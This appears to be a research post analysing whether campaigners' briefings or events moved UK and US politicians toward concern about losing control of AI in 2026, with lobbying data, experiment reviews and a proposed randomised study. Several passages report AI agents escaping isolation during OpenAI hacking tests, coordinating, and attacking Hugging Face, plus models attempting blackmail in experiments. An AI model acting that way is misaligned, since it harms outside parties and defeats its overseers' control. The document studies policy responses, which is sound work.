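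Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but nobody can enforce it in court. The outside auditor is close to the third of Burnham's safeguards, so Trump has signed a weak version of one of the remedies even though he rejects warnings about the danger of AI. He may have wanted to reassure voters or prevent a law, and neither motive requires him to believe that AI could escape control.

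The rule used above for the Lords debate is to count statements that people might lose control of AI. Under that rule, Burnham's remark about systems that improve themselves "without human direction" counts, and the name of an office does not.

### Beijing and the Security Council

The United States and China use different names for their talks on AI. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the American side announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said that both governments had agreed to the term, Axios reported. The Chinese statement a day later called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune. Beijing said that it valued Washington's use of the new term, but this doesn't commit China to using it. Neither name shows what the two sides will discuss. The channel for AI-related incidents, which they announced at the same time, is better evidence of their concerns,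 because governments set up such channels when they expect something to go wrong. But the incident they expect could easily be a cyberattack that each side might blame on the other.

Chinese leaders have said for years that people must control AI. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, includes the principle that AI should always remain under human control. Three years later, Burnham presented this principle, in almost the same words, as a firm limit. In November 2024, Xi and Joe Biden, then the US president, affirmed that humans rather than AI should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

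These statements are hard to interpret. The nuclear statement covers a single decision, and a government could keep to it while racing to build superintelligence. In Chinese technology policy, officials often use "controllable" for technology that doesn't depend on foreign suppliers, and they could also mean AI that doesn't produce text the Communist Party dislikes. China's statements are therefore good evidence that its government endorses human control as a principle, but they are weak evidence that it fears the particular danger campaigners describe, and they don't amount to support for a ban.

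On 23 September, Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, briefed the UN Security Council on the risks of AI. The council's 15 members include the UK, the US and China, so representatives of all three governments heard the warning that day. Diplomats usually speak on instructions from their capitals, so their replies are better evidence of their governments' views than of their own. The choice of speakers also shows that heads of large AI companies can address governments much more easily than most campaigners can.

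### What 530 meetings can show

lgonza and a co-author tried to measure this difference in access in the UK. They used two public records. One is the list of outside meetings that ministers have to disclose, and the other is the register of consultant lobbyists, who work for paying clients. The records ran from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025.

| | AI industry | Others |
|---|---|---|
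| AI-related meetings with ministers in all departments | 530 | About 1 for ControlAI |
| At the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) | 314, about five a week | 0 for ControlAI |
| Voices in DSIT's meetings on AI | 8.7 | 1 |
| Meetings at DSIT | 37 for Google and DeepMind | 28 for all non-industry voices together |

The writers, whose group works with ControlAI, use these figures to argue that it faces much richer opponents. They acknowledge that the records leave out informal contacts and meetings with special advisers and MPs. They also say that a meeting is not in itself evidence of undue influence.

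The figures are not quite consistent. If 28 non-industry voices were outnumbered 8.7 to 1, there were about 244 industry voices, for a total of 272 rather than 314. If all 314 meetings were with industry, the ratio would be about 11 to 1. Some meetings may have fitted neither category, or "voices" and meetings may be different units. Industry would still be far ahead in any of these cases.

It is less clear what industry's lead in access means, because a minister who meets Google might discuss data centres, training schemes or hospital software and hear nothing for or against the warning about superintelligence. A meeting therefore shows that a minister had contact with a company, but not necessarily that the minister heard an argument about superintelligence. Showing that the meeting persuaded the minister would require knowing what the minister thought before and after it.

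The two columns also don't correspond to opponents and supporters of the warning. Two days before he spoke to the Liaison Committee, Burnham talked to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind. Both signed the 2023 letter on extinction risk. Burnham says his statement resulted partly from conversations with AI companies, but the post's method would count both calls as contact with industry. Moving just the 37 meetings with Google and DeepMind to the other column would reduce the ratio from 8.7 to about 3.2. That would also be wrong, because most of those meetings probably had nothing to do with extinction, but it shows how much the ratio depends on assigning all of a company's meetings to one side.

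ControlAI's lack of recorded meetings with DSIT ministers is also hard to interpret without knowing how many it requested. If ministers refused ten requests, that would be good evidence that they didn't want to hear the warning. If ControlAI never asked, the absence reflects its decision to concentrate on backbenchers. The disclosures record only meetings that took place. A freedom of information request for the invitations that ministers declined might help, though departments can refuse requests that would take too long to answer.

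According to lgonza, the records cover the same 16 months as ControlAI's campaign, but they end in December 2025, while the campaign's figures run to May 2026. More importantly, the records end seven months before Burnham took office. They show whom Starmer's ministers met, so we can't use them to tell whether Burnham's ministers see more people who are worried about superintelligence.

Some of the closest contacts between companies and governments would not appear in a list of meetings. Matt Clifford chairs the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on ambitious research, and the government agreed that he could stay in that post while taking a senior job at Anthropic. Someone who holds both jobs can tell officials what people at Anthropic think without booking a meeting, whether those people are playing down the danger or warning about it. Onwurah wrote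 to ministers to ask what would stop commercially valuable information from passing between ARIA and Anthropic, and whether any conflict of interest would be serious enough to require him to change roles. Her letter isn't evidence that he did anything improper.

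## Whether arguments or events changed politicians' minds

Andy Burnham warned MPs of a "dangerous tipping point" on 30 November 2026, when ControlAI had been briefing parliamentarians for about two years. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had also announced a model it considered too dangerous to release to the public, OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, and an Anthropic researcher had resigned, warning that AI could kill everyone. The press covered all of this, and voters were increasingly worried. Burnham may have been responding to any of these things, or to several at once.

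*Attribution*, or judging how much of a change to credit to a particular cause, is hard here because the causes affected one another. The attack gave journalists a story and campaigners a new example, and both then reached politicians. In September, Bernie Sanders planned a private briefing for members of Congress with speakers including Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned about AI since 2023, and Ajeya Cotra, who had helped to investigate the attack (LaCasse, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, 2026). A senator convinced by that briefing might not know whether an argument or an event had persuaded them.

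### What came before the attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack. According to an investigation by the research nonprofit METR, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July.

| Date | Possible cause | What politicians did |
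|---|---|---|
| To December 2025 | ControlAI's first briefings | Just over 100 signed its statement |
| January to March 2026 | More briefings | The Lords discussed superintelligence or loss of control on four days; MPs proposed emergency shutdown powers |
| April and May | News of Claude Mythos Preview | UK signatures reached 125; 35 US representatives wrote to the White House |
| June | | Obernolte and Trahan published a draft federal law |
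| 11–13 July | The attack on Hugging Face | |
| 23 July | News about the attack | Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act |
| 3 September | | Sanders and Casar announced their bill to ban superintelligence |
| 8–9 September | Jacob Coxon's resignation; OpenAI's call for a safety law | |
| 11 September | | More than 70 UK parliamentarians asked Burnham to back a ban |
| 3 November | The US midterm elections | |
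| 19–30 November | | House members launched a caucus; Burnham gave his warning |

All 125 of ControlAI's signatures, the January debates in the Lords and a good deal of lawmaking in the US states came before the attack, so it can't have caused them. Fortune (2026) reported on 14 June that states were setting rules on what developers must do to prevent a catastrophe, six months after Trump had warned them not to regulate AI.

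By May, 93 MPs and peers had signed ControlAI's statement. About 70 people signed the September letter. Even if none of them had signed the statement, more than half of the people on either list had signed something before the attack, so the attack can't have prompted most of them to sign for the first time. These dates show when people first signed something on the subject, but not when they came to support a ban.

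Coxon, the Anthropic researcher, announced his resignation on 8 September. Two days later, people close to the Senate negotiations told Semafor that his resignation had largely motivated the AI safety bill that John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz were writing, LaCasse reported. Those people had a reason to connect the bill to that week's news, since it made the bill sound urgent. But Thune had already told Reuters in July that the bill would address "catastrophic risks", according to The Indian Express. Coxon's resignation may well have made the senators hurry, but it didn't give them the idea. It can't have inspired the ban proposed by Sanders and Casar either, because they had announced the ban five days before his announcement.

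But the sequence doesn't show that ControlAI's arguments caused the earlier activity. Three peers who spoke in January mentioned reports that AI systems had resorted to blackmail in experiments, so some of them were already responding to less dramatic events.

It is also hard to tell which events prompted politicians to respond. OpenAI emailed congressional offices on 9 September, the day after Coxon resigned, urging them to "act now". California's governor signed two AI safety bills that week. A politician who spoke up on 11 September might have been reacting to the resignation, the email, the bills or the attack, which Congress was still investigating. Not everyone spoke up. Common Dreams quoted critics dismayed that the Senate committee responsible for technology had scheduled no hearings on AI for the next four months.

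### Converts and people who were already worried

A politician who speaks out after an event may have changed their mind, or may have held the same view for years and only then had an occasion to express it. Comparing what the same politicians said before and after the event helps to distinguish these cases.

Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat from Arizona, responded to Coxon's resignation by saying "Washington needs to wake up and take this seriously". He had already told a reporter in the spring that "we need guardrails" because the technology could turn out in very different ways, according to Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*. Cruz promoted his bill on catastrophic risks on television in September, but he too had spoken of "very real downside risks" in the spring, while trying to override the states' AI laws. Josh Hawley opened an inquiry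 into the attack and sent OpenAI 16 questions, but he had co-sponsored a bill on testing AI for loss of control a year earlier.

The events seem to have made these three senators more active, or more alarmed, about an issue they had already noticed. Hawley's case is the clearest, because he moved from sponsoring a bill to using a subcommittee's time. Three senators are far too few to show how Congress as a whole responded, but anyone with the statements of all 535 members could make the same comparison for everyone who spoke in September.

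It also matters what each event showed about AI. Raw Story credited Claude Mythos Preview with reviving Congress's interest in AI, which had been low since a series of private Senate briefings in 2023 and 2024. The senators it quoted discussed hacking, jobs, the Pentagon and whether companies could be trusted to decide when to release such models, but not extinction. The model was good evidence that AI was becoming powerful, but a senator could react to it by wanting only better cyber defences. The attack on Hugging Face was different because AI agents had done something OpenAI hadn't wanted them to do.

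Arguments and events can't be fully separated, as Coxon's resignation illustrates. It was an event only in that it made the news. There had been no accident, and campaigners had been repeating the same warning for years. But Coxon had given up a job at a leading AI company to deliver it, which made it harder to dismiss as marketing.

### Focusing events and ready-made proposals

In *After Disaster* (1997), a study of how disasters affect the policy agenda, the political scientist Thomas Birkland defined a *focusing event* as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or suggests that worse harm is possible, and affects a particular place or community. Politicians and the public learn about it at the same time, so officials can't quietly deal with the problem before anyone asks about it.

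The July attack fits most of this definition. It was sudden and unusual, it harmed one company, and it suggested that more capable agents might do much worse. But people learned about it in stages. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI only worked out on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. Mythos and Coxon fit less well, because neither had hurt anyone.

Birkland found that the political response to a disaster depends on who is ready for it. After an earthquake, American scientists and engineers who had long wanted better building standards and research could take proposals to Congress. No comparable group of experts was pushing for hurricane policy, so after hurricanes Congress talked mostly about relief for the victims. Kingdon similarly argued that windows of opportunity close quickly, so advocates who start designing a solution after one opens will usually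 be too late.

For example, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act three days after OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents. Three days is too short to design a national system of AI audits, and he and Trahan had published an earlier draft in June. The attack may have affected when the bill appeared and how much attention it received, but it can hardly explain most of the bill's contents. It may not explain the timing either, since Obernolte could have already planned to introduce the bill that week.

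If Birkland is right, the attack and the briefings may have increased each other's effect. The attack would have had less effect on legislators who had never heard that AI might escape control, and the briefings would have had less effect in a year without an attack. If so, we can't divide the credit between arguments and events into separate shares that add up to 100%.

### What the exit poll can tell us

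Voters' worries could also explain why politicians became more interested. One exit poll in November found that 56% of voters considered AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring, which doesn't name the pollster.

This figure is of very little use for measuring concern about superintelligence because the question combined two subjects. Someone who had never thought about AI escaping control, but whose electricity bill had gone up, could truthfully agree. So could someone who wanted a data centre to bring jobs to their town. The share of voters influenced by fear of superintelligence could be anything from zero to 56%. A better poll would have asked separately about data centres, jobs and loss of control, and which way each had affected the person's vote.

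The poll also came too late to explain anything politicians did in September, though they could have learned what voters thought in other ways. Bill Foster told Politico that AI was one of the top issues, if not the top issue, among voters at home, and used this to argue for a select committee on AI in the House. Foster had already been saying for some time that AI was dangerous, so voters hadn't persuaded him of that but had given him a better argument to use on his colleagues.

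### What experiments on legislators have found

An experiment can separate the effect of an argument from the effects of everything else going on. Researchers choose at random who receives the argument, so the two groups should otherwise be alike. Both groups read the same news, so a later difference between them is probably due to the argument.

In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices (*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, 2023). The emails contained a story about AI, expert information about AI, or, as a control, only a description of the think tank. Each type had two versions, one emphasising technological competition and the other ethics, and all six emails invited legislators to a webinar.

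The most useful comparison is *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023), which reports experiments conducted with three real lobbyists in two state legislatures between 2016 and 2018.

| Experiment | Legislators or offices | What the researchers varied | What they measured | Effect | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schiff and Schiff | Over 7,300 | A story or expert information by email | Clicks, webinar sign-ups and attendance | Story +34%, information +28%, relative to the control | Attention |
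| Camp and colleagues, 1 | 81 | A briefing in person | Cosponsoring bills | Advocate −1.2 points, staffer +4.0 points | Costly action, though a cheap one |
| Camp and colleagues, 2 | 210 | A research sheet by email | Supportive tweets | −1.4 points | Endorsement |
| Camp and colleagues, 3 | 206 | The same by email and post | Supportive tweets | −0.9 points | Endorsement |
| Camp and colleagues, 4 | 196 | An email from a trade association's president | Supportive tweets | 0 points: nobody tweeted | Endorsement |

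The Schiffs' percentages are relative. If 3% of the control offices had responded, a 34% increase would raise that to about 4%, or roughly 25 more offices in a group of 2,400. A click shows only that someone in the office, possibly an aide, was curious.

The stories Schiff and Schiff tested weren't about superintelligence. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) gives as examples rivalry with China and the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. They ran the study a year before ChatGPT came out, when an email about AI was more of a novelty. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2025), a later study, surveyed 129 state legislators but wasn't an experiment. No published experiment seems to have tested the extinction warning on legislators.

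Camp and colleagues' first experiment is the closest to what ControlAI does. A disabled veteran who knew the legislature well met 22 of the 24 members assigned to him and briefed them on bills to help veterans. They were no more likely to cosponsor those bills than members he hadn't briefed. A legislative staffer gave other members the same information, and the researchers conclude that it was influential when it came from the staffer.

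That conclusion is less certain than it sounds. Members briefed by the staffer supported 26.7% of the bills, against 16.3% in the control group, but by chance he had been given more of the popular bills. Adjusting for this reduces the difference to 4.0 percentage points, with a plausible range from about −2 to +10. An earlier experiment in the same legislature found an increase of about five points, which makes the result more believable.

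The lobbyists' results don't prove that lobbying is useless either. In the second experiment, about 3% of the control group tweeted, and the results are compatible with an increase of up to 1.3 percentage points. The same relative effect as the Schiffs' would have been about one point, which is too small to detect with 210 legislators. The lobbyists were also promoting bills that were already written. Camp and colleagues suggest that lobbying may matter more earlier, when legislators are deciding what to work on. Most campaigners against superintelligence have approached legislators at that earlier stage.

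### The missing experiment

ControlAI can't meet everyone at once, so it could let chance decide whom it meets first. Researchers have randomised timing before. For *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, they persuaded 48 media outlets to publish articles on randomly chosen dates, and found that discussion of the subjects on Twitter rose by 62.7% of a normal day's volume. An experiment with legislators might work like this:

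1. Invite legislators who have never spoken about losing control of AI to a briefing.
2. Divide those who accept at random into an early group, briefed this month, and a late group, briefed in six months.
3. Collect everything both groups say in public before the late briefings begin.
4. Have coders who don't know the groups count the members who say, unprompted, that people could lose control of AI. Signatures, campaign events and speeches that the campaign helped to write don't count.
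5. Compare the groups, then brief the late one.

If another attack happened in month three, both groups would hear about it, so its effect wouldn't be mistaken for an effect of the briefings. Comparing the groups might also show whether briefed legislators react more strongly to events, as Birkland's work suggests, though detecting that would take a much bigger sample.

Suppose that 5% of the late group speak up and the researchers want to detect a rise to 15%. They want 80% power, meaning that a real effect of that size would show up in four out of five such studies. The usual formula is:

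people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, and 0.84 corresponds to 80% power. The formula gives 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.1275) / 0.01, or about 137 members per group, and a slightly more cautious version gives 140. With that many in each group, about seven members of the late group and 21 of the early group would speak up.

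| Speak up without a briefing | Speak up after one | Legislators needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15% | 140 |
| 5% | 10% | 430 |
| 5% | 8% | 1,050 |
| 1.5% | 4.5% | 500 |

The last row may be the most realistic, since by a strict count only eight members of Congress (1.5%) had said publicly that AI could escape control or threaten humanity.

Randomising people after they accept an invitation reduces the number of legislators needed. If the researchers randomised the invitations instead and only half of those invited came, a rise from 5% to 15% among those who attended would be a rise from 5% to just 10% among everyone invited. Detecting that would take 860 legislators, more than there are MPs. But if they randomise after acceptance, the results would apply only to people willing to attend.

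Finding 280 such people would also be slow in Britain, where ControlAI held about ten meetings a month. The US states have over 7,000 legislators, so 280 would be about 4% of them.

### When colleagues talk to each other

Legislators in the early group may tell colleagues in the late group what they heard. Adam Zelizer, who helped run the lobbying experiments, briefed about 75 legislators in a Southern state on randomly chosen bills. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, he said that lawmakers take cues from their best-informed colleagues.

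This *spillover* makes a briefing look less effective than it is. Suppose briefings raise the share who speak from 5% to 15% in the early group, and gossip raises it from 5% to 8% in the late group. With 140 people in each group, the briefings have produced about 18 extra speakers, 14 in the early group and four in the late one. But comparing 15% with 8% gives only about ten.

Researchers could reduce the problem by randomising whole legislatures instead of individuals. They could also measure it by briefing many members in some states, a few in others and none in the rest, then comparing the unbriefed members across the three sets of states. Both designs need more people because members of one legislature tend to behave alike. If researchers randomised clusters of ten members, with a modest correlation of 0.05 between members of a cluster, the sample would have to be 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45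 times as large, or about 200 people per group.

### Can anyone evaluate advocacy?

The political scientist Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt of the Roosevelt Institute would probably doubt that such a study could settle much. Their 2011 article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy*, compares the American campaigns for health care reform and for limits on carbon emissions. Supporters of both spent years and a great deal of money, and had detailed plans ready. Congress passed health care reform in 2010, but the climate bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt write that the difference may have been mostly "dumb luck".

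They give several reasons why effects are hard to trace. A campaign may achieve nothing for decades and then succeed suddenly. One group's work may benefit another. Opponents learn, so a tactic that worked once may not work again. Phoning Congress in large numbers, for example, stopped being effective once everyone did it. They conclude that funders should rely on people who know the politics well to judge organisations over long periods, instead of trying to measure each project. They also warn that advocates have strong incentives to exaggerate their importance.

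Much of this applies to superintelligence. An experiment on 280 ordinary legislators would not show how the few people who matter most would respond. Camp and colleagues had to leave party leaders out of their second experiment because the lobbyist insisted on contacting all of them. Researchers also cannot run a randomised experiment on the prime minister, because there is only one.

But evaluators can learn about advocacy even when it is hard to measure. In a reply in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, professional evaluators agreed that they can rarely predict how change will happen, but said they have tools besides randomised trials. They ask campaigners to explain how they expect to succeed, then check which of those assumptions turn out to be wrong.

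Dates can also set upper limits that rule out some of the larger claims. Twelve of the 29 founding members of the House caucus had signed the letter of May 2026, so at most 17 can have first become interested in the risks of advanced AI because of the July attack. The number could be zero, since the other 17 may have been interested for years without signing anything.

Comparing countries might also help separate the effect of campaigners' briefings from that of the attack. Legislators everywhere could read about the attack in the same week, but campaigners had briefed far more of them in some countries than in others. ControlAI may have met a fifth of Canada's federal lawmakers by May. If mentions of losing control of AI rose much more among Canadian politicians than Australian ones after July, the briefings would be a plausible explanation. But ControlAI might have chosen Canada because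 its politicians were already receptive, so researchers would first have to check that mentions had followed similar trends in both countries before the attack.

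## Why impressions can differ from the record

In September 2026, Congress was investigating the attack on Hugging Face and three senators were writing a bill on catastrophic risks. That same week, JB Branch of the campaign group Public Citizen asked, "Why isn't Congress listening?" (Common Dreams). Eight months earlier, the blogger lovkush wrote of the Lords debate on a moratorium, "I cannot believe this happened" (*A pause on superintelligent AI?*). Others have complained since 2023 that politicians hear too much about extinction.

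### Three impressions

The complaint that politicians aren't listening is at least three years old. The Washington Examiner's *Organizer of AI 'pause' letter warns Congress is not moving fast enough* quoted Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who founded the Future of Life Institute, as saying in October 2023 that Congress had to "walk the walk and pass the laws". In September 2026 the journalist Jim VandeHei said Congress should "clear everything else" to understand what AI companies were seeing, but added, "but they won't". Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) make a similar complaint about voters, arguing that messages about extinction "have not produced sustained mobilization" and that people worry more when they hear about jobs or mental health.

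People who think politicians have begun to listen usually point to a particular debate or hearing. lovkush was impressed that the peers had "done their background reading", and predicted that anyone who casually dismissed their concerns would soon be on the fringe. In the debate, Baroness Foster said the Lords had now discussed the subject twice in a month, and that this showed growing concern.

A 2023 *Nature* editorial is the best-known statement of the view that politicians have paid too much attention to existential risk from AI. It said that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" and asked for serious discussion of the harms AI was already doing. *Big bang, low bar*, which quotes the editorial, notes that the question of extinction had by then reached the White House and 10 Downing Street. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, cited in *Anthropomorphism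 in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), similarly argue that influential agendas for governing AI can create a "visibility gap" around social, economic and environmental harms.

These assessments measure different things. Branch looked at what Congress had enacted, lovkush judged the Lords against low expectations, and *Nature* compared discussion of extinction with discussion of other subjects. They could all be right, because a legislature could talk about extinction more than it used to, and more than it should, without passing anything.

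Some impressions mainly reflect a person's view of AI. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, disputes the reasoning that leads from self-improving AI to human extinction. Anyone who finds that reasoning as weak as he does will probably think even one debate about it is too many, so their impression is little evidence of how many debates there have been.

Observers can also take different impressions from the same event. Peter Wildeford called the House hearing of June 2025 the most AGI-serious in the history of Congress. *Congress Asks Better Questions* agrees that it included some excellent questions, but notes that most of the talk was about beating China. Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked about a test in which an AI model attempted blackmail. When a witness from Anthropic tried to reassure him, he replied, "I'm not sure I feel a lot better". Representative Torres, by contrast,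 treated superintelligence as a prize, saying that the first country to reach it would probably be the superpower of the century. Someone who watched only clips of Dunn would have a much more favorable view of the hearing than someone who sat through all of it.

### How the warning can seem to have failed

The most common mistake is to judge politicians' attention by the laws they pass. When Tegmark complained, correctly, that Congress had passed no law, he was one of 23 experts whom Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had invited to advise senators on AI. President Biden had also described an Oval Office meeting about whether AI could "overtake human thinking and planning", according to the Washington Examiner.

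In 2026 Branch cited similar evidence, namely the lack of comprehensive federal regulation, of safety standards and of an agency to investigate serious incidents. These are all binding outcomes, which legislators can fail to produce for many reasons besides not listening. Eric Michael Garcia of The Independent went further and said there had been "almost zero hearings" on how AI threatens national security, privacy and employment. That is hard to reconcile with Stanford HAI's count of 102 witnesses in 2025 alone at AI-related hearings, whose subjects included national security and privacy.

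Campaigners may also not know who already agrees with them. Brad Sherman, a Democratic congressman from California, said in a 2007 speech that engineered intelligence might be even more explosive than the spread of nuclear weapons. He expected intelligent computers to help people build still more intelligent ones, in "a positive feedback loop". He also argued that keeping a malevolent computer in a box would not make it harmless, because somebody would do its bidding in return for a good stock tip. When he later held up the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at a congressional hearing and recommended it, some people who worry about AI took this as a success for the book.

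One commentator who found Sherman's speech asked "How the heck has this guy been in Congress the whole time" without people in the field hearing about him. Another called it a "major dropped ball" and explained that people worried about AI had mostly ruled out political advocacy, so nobody was getting to know members of Congress. Several groups had been in touch with Sherman's office in recent years, so not everyone was surprised. The episode inspired zroe1 to have Claude research every member of Congress.

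For years, anyone counting sympathetic politicians would have missed Sherman, and so underestimated the warning's success. Anyone who first noticed him at the hearing might then have counted him as a convert and credited a book with persuading him, though he had already held the view for 18 years.

Politicians can also agree in private but say nothing publicly, sometimes because they think they are alone. Psychologists use the term *pluralistic ignorance* for cases where most members of a group hold a belief but each wrongly assumes that the others don't. The MPs and staff who told ControlAI that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction" may have misjudged their colleagues in this way. Experts can also discourage discussion of a subject. Tegmark said that he tried to bring up superintelligence at Schumer's forum, and that another speaker advised against it. A senator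 who heard nothing about superintelligence that day could have concluded that the experts weren't worried, and the experts could have taken the senators to be uninterested.

Refusals may also be easier to remember than agreement. In the earlier illustration, in which ControlAI approached every member of four legislatures, about 12 politicians ignored or declined it for every one who signed. A campaigner could therefore run an unusually successful campaign and still spend most days being ignored. The person who said that ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes is much more memorable than someone who simply signed. Nobody seems to have measured how much this affects campaigners' judgement, so it is only a plausible explanation.

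Finally, impressions go out of date. Someone who stopped following British politics in mid-September 2026 would remember that the prime minister had refused to back a ban and spoke mainly of national security, but would have missed his November warning that people could lose control. Trippenbach and colleagues published their paper eight months before the attack on Hugging Face, so it can't show how voters responded to the attack.

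Old impressions can also be too optimistic. As prime minister in 2023, Rishi Sunak referred to the threat of "superintelligent" AI, but British ministers in early 2026 mostly avoided the word.

### How it can seem to have succeeded

Campaigns count their own signatures, and other people then repeat the count as if the signatories had backed more than they did. Lord Clement-Jones told the Lords on 29 January that more than 100 parliamentarians backed ControlAI's campaign. In the speech, which lovkush reproduces, he then listed the campaign's proposals: a ban on deliberately developing superintelligence, a prohibition on dangerous capabilities, proof of safety before deployment, and licences for advanced AI. The statement the parliamentarians had signed asked only for binding regulation of the most powerful systems, but a listener would naturally conclude that they wanted a ban.

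News stories about different lists often involve the same few people. Ted Lieu signed a statement on extinction risk in 2023, appears among the members of Congress who have publicly worried about it, signed both House letters of 2026, joined the AI safety caucus and wrote the AI Kill Switch Act. Someone who saw a headline about each of these six might think concern was spreading through Congress, when all six were partly about Lieu. Counting each person once, instead of counting events, avoids this mistake.

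Politicians are also polite, in public as well as to visitors. Lord Stevenson began his speech on 29 January by congratulating Lord Hunt on "securing this important debate". He then asked the minister to confirm that the government had no plan to suppress the development of superintelligence, which was close to the opposite of what Hunt wanted. A search for peers who called the subject important would wrongly count Stevenson as a supporter of Hunt's position. Campaigners could make the same mistake about a politician who thanked them warmly.

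The last source of false success is harder to spot, because politicians often discuss hacking and extinction together. In her speech that day, Foster described an attack that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had carried out with Anthropic's model, which did 80% to 90% of the tasks by itself. A few sentences later she asked the government to recognise extinction as a security priority. Foster clearly fears both, but a colleague who found the hacking alarming and extinction far-fetched might also call AI a grave threat. The government could then spend more on cyber defences, and a campaigner could count that spending as a response to the extinction warning.

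### What studies of misperception have found

A campaigner's impression of what politicians think and a politician's impression of what voters think are both *second-order beliefs*, meaning beliefs about other people's beliefs. Political scientists have compared such beliefs with survey results on several other subjects and found large errors.

For *Bias In Perceptions of Public Opinion Among Political Elites* (2017), Broockman and Skovron surveyed about 1,800 American state legislators and candidates in October 2014, with a response rate of 20.8%. They asked each politician what percentage of people in their district would agree with certain policies, then compared the answers with a survey of 56,200 members of the public.

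| Policy | Average support in the districts | Politicians' average estimate | Error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background checks for all gun sales | 84.3% | 48.5% | −35.8 |
| Ban on assault rifles | 57.5% | 39.0% | −18.5 |
| Police may question anyone they think is in the country illegally | 38.2% | 50.1% | +12.0 |
| Abortion always a matter of choice | 55.3% | 46.0% | −9.3 |
| Legal status for some illegal immigrants | 45.9% | 37.2% | −8.7 |
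| Same-sex marriage | 56.6% | 49.6% | −7.0 |
| Religious exemptions from covering birth control | 43.6% | 47.1% | +3.6 |

On every issue, politicians overestimated how conservative their constituents were. They had a good idea of which districts were more liberal than others, but they placed nearly all of them too far to the right. Both parties made this mistake, but Republicans' errors were larger. Broockman and Skovron suspect this is partly because politicians hear more from Republicans. In 2008, Republican citizens were 39% more likely than Democrats to say they had contacted their House member's office. Researchers have since found a similar bias among representatives in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland.

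The aides who advise politicians also misjudge what constituents think. *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2018) surveyed 101 senior staffers from 91 congressional offices in August 2016 and found that 91% underestimated their constituents' support for background checks on gun sales, and 78% underestimated support for limits on carbon dioxide. Every Democratic staffer underestimated support for repealing Barack Obama's health care law, and nearly every Republican overestimated it, so their own preferences seem to have influenced their estimates. Staffers who relied more on business and conservative groups for information also made bigger errors. Only 9.6% of those invited took part. They resembled other senior staff in most respects, but a larger share worked for Democrats.

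In an experiment in the same survey, staffers were more likely to treat letters from businesses as representative of their constituents than letters from ordinary people. If that also holds for AI, companies' frequent contact with legislators might affect legislators' views of both the technology and what voters want.

Mildenberger and Tingley (2017), in *Beliefs about Climate Beliefs*, used six surveys to study second-order beliefs about climate change. The samples included two of the American public (1,815 and 2,073 people), one of the Chinese public (1,659), 1,054 scholars of international relations, and just over 100 congressional staff. The staff came from the same 2016 survey, so the two studies are not independent. People in both countries underestimated how many of their fellow citizens believed that the climate was warming. Those who did not believe it themselves gave lower estimates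 than those who did, a pattern known as *egocentric bias*.

A general tendency to underestimate agreement would make a worried campaigner think that few politicians share the worry, while egocentric bias would make the campaigner think that many do. Egocentric bias may be a particular problem for professionals. In the Niskanen Center's *Elites misperceive the public* (2024), the political scientist Alexander Furnas reports that officials, lobbyists and media figures all assume that public opinion is closer to their own than it is.

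Correcting a misperception might not change what anyone does. Mildenberger and Tingley found that telling Americans that 98% of Chinese people believed global warming was happening increased their support for climate policy. But a later study of more than 5,000 people in Germany and the United States casts doubt on such effects, according to Carbon Brief's *Correcting climate 'misperceptions' may not boost climate action*. Learning that colleagues agree may therefore not be enough to make a politician act.

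These studies all concern other issues, so we can't infer from them which way people err about superintelligence. Guns and abortion have divided American parties for decades, while superintelligence has no settled party line. The direction of the error can also vary by subject. On foreign policy, for example, American elites tend to underestimate how far the public agrees with them.

The nearest equivalent on AI is a set of studies published in June 2026, consisting of an online survey of 309 people and three laboratory experiments with about 250 people each. Participants consistently underestimated how positively other people felt about AI, which made them less willing to use it themselves. But the participants weren't legislators, and the studies were about adopting AI tools.

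No published study seems to have asked legislators how many of their constituents or colleagues worry about losing control of AI. Such a study would be easy to run. Researchers could start by asking members of Congress to guess how many Americans oppose or support new data centres in their area, which the Annenberg Public Policy Center put at 49% and 21% in 2026. Then they could ask each member, in confidence, whether AI might escape human control, and what share of the chamber would say yes. If 40% said yes but the average guess was 10%, and those who answered were typical of the rest, members would be badly underestimating how many of their colleagues held this view.

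### Do extinction warnings crowd out other harms?

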